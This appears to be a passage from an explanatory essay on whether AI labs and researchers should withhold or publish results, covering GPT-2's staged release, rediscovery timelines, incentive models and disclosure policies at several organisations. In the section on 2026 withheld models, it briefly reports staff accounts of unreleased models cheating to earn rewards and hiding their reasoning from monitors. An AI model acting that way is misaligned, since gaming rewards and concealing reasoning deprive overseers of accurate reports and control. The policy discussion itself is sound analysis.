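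They also rejected the argument that withholding is pointless because someone else will soon publish. If every lab reasoned that way, none would withhold anything, so they wanted researchers to ask which decision the whole field should adopt. This is a fair reply to Huyen's point about replication only if other labs can be persuaded to go along. Leahy was persuaded, but the Brown students were not, and their public copy was enough to end the delay.

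A survey taken during the staged release suggests that many researchers would have accepted some restraint. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) responded in September and October 2019. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of the ethical implications before work comes out. Only 20% agreed strongly, and the question did not cover whether reviewers should be able to stop a paper.

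Among the researchers, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same about the trained model. OpenAI had similarly described GPT-2's methods while initially withholding the full model.

### Was this differential intellectual progress?

GPT-2 is a poor example of withholding research to protect the safety lead, because the technical paper contained the insight relevant to capabilities. The paper showed that a larger version of an existing design, trained on more text, began to translate, summarise and answer questions without specific training for any of those tasks. OpenAI said it expected more computing power and data to improve the results further. Other developers could learn this from the paper without having the weights.

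Shevlane and Dafoe explain that a scientific insight is most useful to very capable groups that had not quite reached it themselves, code to less skilled people, and weights to those who cannot afford to train a model. The groups likely to build much more powerful AI are the very capable ones. Withholding GPT-2's weights therefore did little to reduce *b*, the boost that publication gives to capabilities. Nvidia, for example, had a much larger model within six months. A lab trying to slow capabilities would have withheld the paper and had much less reason to worry about the weights.

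OpenAI acknowledged in February that nobody could control research in this area without slowing AI as a whole, and it didn't propose such a slowdown.

The release fits Bostrom's older idea of differential technological development somewhat better, because OpenAI tried to give defenders a head start. In May it published outputs from unreleased models so that others could build detectors in advance. But the head start was small. The simple detector that came with those outputs was only 74% accurate on unrestricted text from the full model, and OpenAI released its much better detector in November, along with the full model.

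### Withheld models and methods in 2026

AI companies are again holding back models, with much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. Anthropic at first limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to defensive security work by selected organisations, after the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. These companies keep the weights and control access through their own services, so they can change the terms later, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2's weights after releasing them.

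Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees now doubt that the newest models are fit for public release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models that cheat to earn rewards in training and sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and it isn't clear how common their views are, but both companies acknowledged in response that safety might slow their work.

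With GPT-2, OpenAI feared what users would do, whereas these employees fear what the model itself will do, some of which it can do without leaving the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping a model secret also may not slow capabilities research if the developer uses it for that research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using one unreleased model heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so safety is not always the reason for keeping a model private.

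This has led to a new objection, that companies use hidden models to build their successors without outside scrutiny. Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that the gap between internal and public models makes AI development less transparent and intensifies the race. He would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. Patel (2026) proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the public should have access to a model for at least 90 days before a company uses it to help develop the next one. Either rule would expose problems that a company's own staff might miss, but it would also give the company a strong reason to release a model it had doubts about. If that model were good at breaking into computers, releasing it could itself cause harm.

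Anthropic and OpenAI have also withheld a scientific insight. On 5 December 2026, they announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They told the US government first, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

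The case for secrecy under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is stronger here than it was for GPT-2. A defence already exists, and people can adopt it without knowing how the attack works. But replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer than installing a patch, so publishing the methods now would help attackers while many systems were still exposed. The delay may not last, since two companies found weaknesses independently and others, who now know from the announcement that there is something to find, could do the same. Outsiders also can't check from the statement how urgent the danger is, because the companies did not name the affected algorithms.

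## Does secrecy give safety research a lead or slow it down?

Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptographic findings only have to stay secret until people have moved to the newer standards. Most insights relevant to AI capabilities have no such end date, and withholding one helps only if doing so slows capabilities research more than safety research.

### Who gains more from a shared insight?

One argument for secrecy is that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, and they have more money and computing power. If both groups can use a result, the larger one will probably find more uses for it and test them sooner. Withholding a result also keeps the decision open, because nobody can take back a publication.

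Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, takes this reasoning to its limit and argues that researchers should publish almost nothing about AI. Leake thinks hardly any result helps alignment alone, because a safe design is only a few changes away from an unsafe one. Like Conjecture, Leake thinks that even drawing attention to an idea that is already public can do harm. Leake would prefer that trusted alignment researchers share their work privately, but concedes that no system for doing so exists and advises them to keep their ideas to themselves for now.

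One reply used the same imbalance to argue against secrecy. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would speed up by only about 10%, so the accidental help it gets from safety papers should be smaller still. But if a ban on publishing halved the pace of safety research, the whole loss would fall on safety. The reply's weakness is that a single idea can matter more than the number of people working on it would imply. Some people think reinforcement learning from human feedback was such an idea, because it helped OpenAI turn an erratic text predictor into a popular product. Others doubt that it sped up capabilities research much.

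The basic rule already allows for the imbalance, because it measures *a* and *b* in months. A commenter on *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (Kosoy, 2020) suggested comparing a result's ratio of safety to capability progress with that of the rest of the field. Suppose the field makes one unit of safety progress and five units of capability progress each month. A result worth one unit of safety and four of capability then lengthens the safety lead, because it saves safety researchers a month of work and capabilities researchers only four-fifths of a month.

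Capabilities researchers may also ignore most of what safety researchers publish. Another critic of Leake pointed out that machine learning has plenty of ideas but lacks evidence about which ones work. Speculating in public about a possible improvement therefore gives away little compared with publishing a careful experiment that shows it works.

Withholding results also does harm that nobody can reverse, since safety researchers can't recover the months they spent without a result. The harm is greatest for those outside the large companies, who depend on published work and may repeat what somebody has already done in private. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris (2026), who leads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, listed what he doesn't get to learn as an outsider. He thought the most important gap in his knowledge was how companies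 train their current models to be safe, what problems come up and how staff deal with them. Very little is public about character training, for example, which shapes how a model behaves and what it appears to value.

### When understanding a system helps improve it

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained model. A developer who can see how a model reaches its answers is more likely to notice dangerous aims, but can also see why the model fails and how to make it more capable. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, MIRI's Nate Soares supported this research but argued that some of it should eventually become private.

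Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that closing the field would hinder the growth it needed. But he expected that if the field ever succeeded enough to matter, it would find serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. He therefore proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He thought it much more urgent to stop people publishing outright capabilities research.

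A commenter objected that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it is more like building good software tools, the commenter argued, secrecy does more harm, because such tools improve when thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if every developer could then look inside their own models fairly easily.

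There was little evidence that interpretability had advanced capabilities. Another commenter knew of only two papers in which it had led to better language models, both from the same lab. Most improvements had come from scale and from trial and error. But trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may come to rely more on understanding how the models work.

### Criticism and public warning

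Mistakes last longer when few people can look for them, but publishing a safety paper doesn't mean that anyone will check it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and Navaie assessed it alone, but even the upper end of the margin of error for the share of papers citing such a check was only 28%. Openness is helping the field find mistakes much less than it could.

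Outsiders also can't hold developers to account for work they don't know about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between countries would encourage secrecy and make it harder to have a serious public debate about the risks.

Paul Christiano made a more specific case for openness in 2023. He had helped set up ARC Evals, a team that tested what AI models could do, and he wanted people to share information about the abilities and limits of existing language models, especially agents, which use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. The information included test results, the tests themselves and small details of agent design that were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that sharing it could attract investment and speed up AI development.

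Christiano thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the harm from acceleration. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions with it, and governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. The people pushing hardest for progress already know their models well, so published tests mostly inform everyone else. Earlier investment also uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later on, when a day would be worth roughly twice as much because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

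Others in the field seem to have agreed that measurement, at least, was worth the risk. Before funding better tests of language models, a team at Open Philanthropy asked 47 experienced people working on AI risk whether this would help or harm. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive. One sceptic doubted that anybody had a workable plan for reacting once tests revealed dangerous capabilities, and wanted firm limits on capabilities instead. Christiano's argument is also stronger for test results than for training methods, because the public learns little about the danger from training methods, while developers learn a lot about how to build the next model.

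### Correcting the rule for rediscovery

In the basic rule, *b* is what rivals gain from having a result compared with never having it, but often they would have found it themselves. Suppose *a* is 3 months and *b* is 4, so publishing shortens the safety lead by a month and withholding is better. If rivals would find the result in two months anyway, publishing can't bring their system forward by more than two months, so *b* falls to 2. If they would have kept the result to themselves, *a* is still 3, because safety researchers would never have seen it otherwise. Publishing then lengthens the lead by a month.

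| When rivals would find the result | What they would do with it | *a* | *b* | Effect of publishing on the safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | — | 3 | 4 | −1 month |
| In 6 months | Keep it private | 3 | 4 | −1 month |
| In 3 months | Keep it private | 3 | 3 | None |
| In 2 months | Keep it private | 3 | 2 | +1 month |
| In 2 months | Publish it | 2 | 2 | None |

In the last row, safety researchers would have read the result in two months anyway, so publishing it now saves them only two months as well.

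The correction assumes that the rivals who find the result are the ones who would build dangerous AI first. If only the leading developer is about to find it, publishing may not bring dangerous AI much sooner, but it will help everyone else catch up. That removes the extra time Bostrom thought a careful leader would need.

Rediscovery also weakens the argument that a silent group can always publish later, because that option loses its value once a rival has the result. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that researchers who hear a dangerous insight from a colleague keep it secret only until they would have learned it some other way. That point is hard to judge, because someone who already knows an idea may drift towards it and believe they found it independently.

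### Why rivals might share

Whether rivals would keep a result private depends on what they gain by sharing it. Scientists publish even though they compete with each other, and two philosophers of science have built models to explain why.

In Michael Strevens's model, several groups are trying to make the same discovery and the first to succeed gets all the credit. Exchanging information makes each group more likely to succeed. If it speeds them up equally, it doesn't change who is likely to come first, so each group does better under an agreement to share everything than under one to share nothing. This case for openness fails when one group gains more than another. For example, if sharing saves the leading lab one month and its rival four, the leader may lose the race, so it has a reason to keep quiet. The rival then has no reason to share either.

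Remco Heesen's model divides a project into stages. A scientist who publishes a stage gets credit for it but gives up a head start on the next one. Publishing is always the scientist's better choice if early stages bring at least as much credit, relative to their difficulty, as later ones. This condition is unlikely to hold in AI, where most of the money comes once a company has a product to sell.

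Even where these models predict openness, they don't show that it is good for safety. In the models, earlier discovery is a benefit, but for dangerous AI it may be the main harm. One paper applying them to AI therefore suggested that developers agree to share only their safety results, which shouldn't affect who wins.

But safety results can give one competitor an advantage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research may also advance capabilities, or that the shared knowledge and resources may help one rival more than the other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on the two governments' AI safety institutes, points out that making a system safer also makes it more reliable, and customers pay for reliability. An agreement to share safety results would be easiest to keep if it covered only findings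 that don't improve anyone's product.

### How long withheld insights stay exclusive

The best-documented case is GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, which OpenAI described in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model within seven months. Meta took 23 months to complete a deliberate replication and make its weights available to researchers.

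Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have built a model like GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it in about six months. Scaling laws predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. His 90% range was 1 to 18 months. Under the corrected rule, publication sped up the nearest rivals by at most about six months, if his central estimate is right.

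Computing power was the main obstacle for most developers trying to match GPT-3, and expertise came second. DeepMind and Google already had both, but they did not know that such models were so useful and improved so predictably. Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up its imitators, which counts against Christiano's view that information about capabilities does little to accelerate the field. Cottier also thought that delaying papers had probably worked. He estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the paper on its rival model, Gopher, for nine, partly to delay wide access to such models.

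Later secrets have lasted for similar periods. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Anthropic and OpenAI had both worked out the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them. Withholding the paper would not have kept the laws from DeepMind's closest rivals.

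Shlegeris guessed that inside access to a leading AI company was worth as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company staff he asked gave similar answers. The figure measures how useful inside information is for making AI go well, so it is weak evidence of how long a particular training method stays secret. It is also specific to Shlegeris, who hears more from company researchers than most outsiders do. He expected the gap to grow if one company pulled ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, because it would feel less pressure to release its models.

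Secret methods may also matter less at the frontier than below it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separated the effects of scale, shared techniques and each developer's private techniques. Private and shared techniques contributed equally to making smaller models more efficient, but private ones did less to advance the frontier. Secrecy may therefore do more to stop others from building cheap, capable models than to determine who has the strongest one.

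MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that followers catch up very quickly. It tracks how much computation developers needed to train a model that reached a given test score. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how the results are averaged. The older estimate of a threefold yearly fall covered only the first phase of training up to 2023. MIRI's overall forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

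If this estimate is roughly right, a capability doesn't stay rare for long after one company demonstrates it. But the estimate can't show how long any particular insight stayed secret, because followers might have read a paper, made the discovery themselves, trained on the leader's outputs or learned only that the capability was possible. The estimate also doesn't measure how quickly the most capable models improve.

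The estimate is also uncertain. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the yearly improvement ranges from a factor of 2 at one score level to about 30,000 at another. Many proprietary models are missing because outsiders don't know how much computation they used, and newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that changing some statistical assumptions can shift such estimates almost tenfold, and that much of the improvement may come from better data instead of better algorithms. If so, a rule about withholding research papers would leave out much of what lets followers catch up.

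Secrets can also leak without anyone publishing them. A company can lock up a file of model weights, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can reveal a valuable one in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen.

### Rules between secrecy and publication

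Kosoy thought the right policy would change over time. As long as no group is likely to build safe AI alone, progress is a collective effort and researchers should publish most results. Near the end, when one group might be able to build it alone, the incentives for secrecy become stronger. Several organisations have tried to write rules that fall between full secrecy and full publication.

Conjecture labels each project secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to whole groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation. Conjecture discourages the private label because the boundaries of a group are vague. One coordinator has access to everything, initially Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, who had earlier decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a senior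 leader, loses their job. The system lets people collaborate without making everything public, but it gives the coordinator a great deal of power, and outsiders can't tell whether the coordinator has classified a project sensibly.

Anthropic weighs each release separately, comparing its expected safety benefit with the risk of speeding up capabilities. It treats no category of research as automatically safe to publish, and it formally reviews difficult cases. This approach is close to comparing *a* with *b*, and it avoids withholding harmless work by default. But Anthropic has published less detail about its procedure than Conjecture has, so others will find Anthropic's harder to copy or criticise.

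Navaie proposed a four-level disclosure ladder in July 2026. Researchers would publish everything, publish with dangerous details removed, share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, or delay release until the risk falls. To restrict anything, they would need approval from a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer. The committee would have to describe who might misuse the material and how, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. It would record the restriction in a public log, with its members' names, and anyone could appeal to a fresh committee.

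This would let outsiders see that a secret existed and challenge the reasons for it, which would solve a problem that MIRI's donors and critics complained about. Rivals could also use the log to learn where to look, and Cottier's findings suggest that may be enough for the best-funded ones. Navaie has tested a scoring system for published papers, but the committee would face much harder decisions.

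Google DeepMind's reported policy looks like the delayed-release step on the ladder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research.

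An embargo can slow the spread of capabilities whatever its motive, and six months is how long Cottier thought GPT-3's main insight would have stayed secret. But the motive affects what a company withholds. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the new rules also made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in DeepMind's products. A company trying to protect the safety lead would usually want other developers to know about such weaknesses, especially if their models might share them.

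The restrictions may have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep researchers. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical workers, found that DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires it counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, DeepMind went from hiring about 12 of these workers for each one who left to hiring about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and its researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to do research. Staff also told Nolan about higher pay elsewhere, low morale and valuable shares in companies about to go public, and one former engineer complained of having to build products. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind was Anthropic, which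 also withholds most of its capabilities research.
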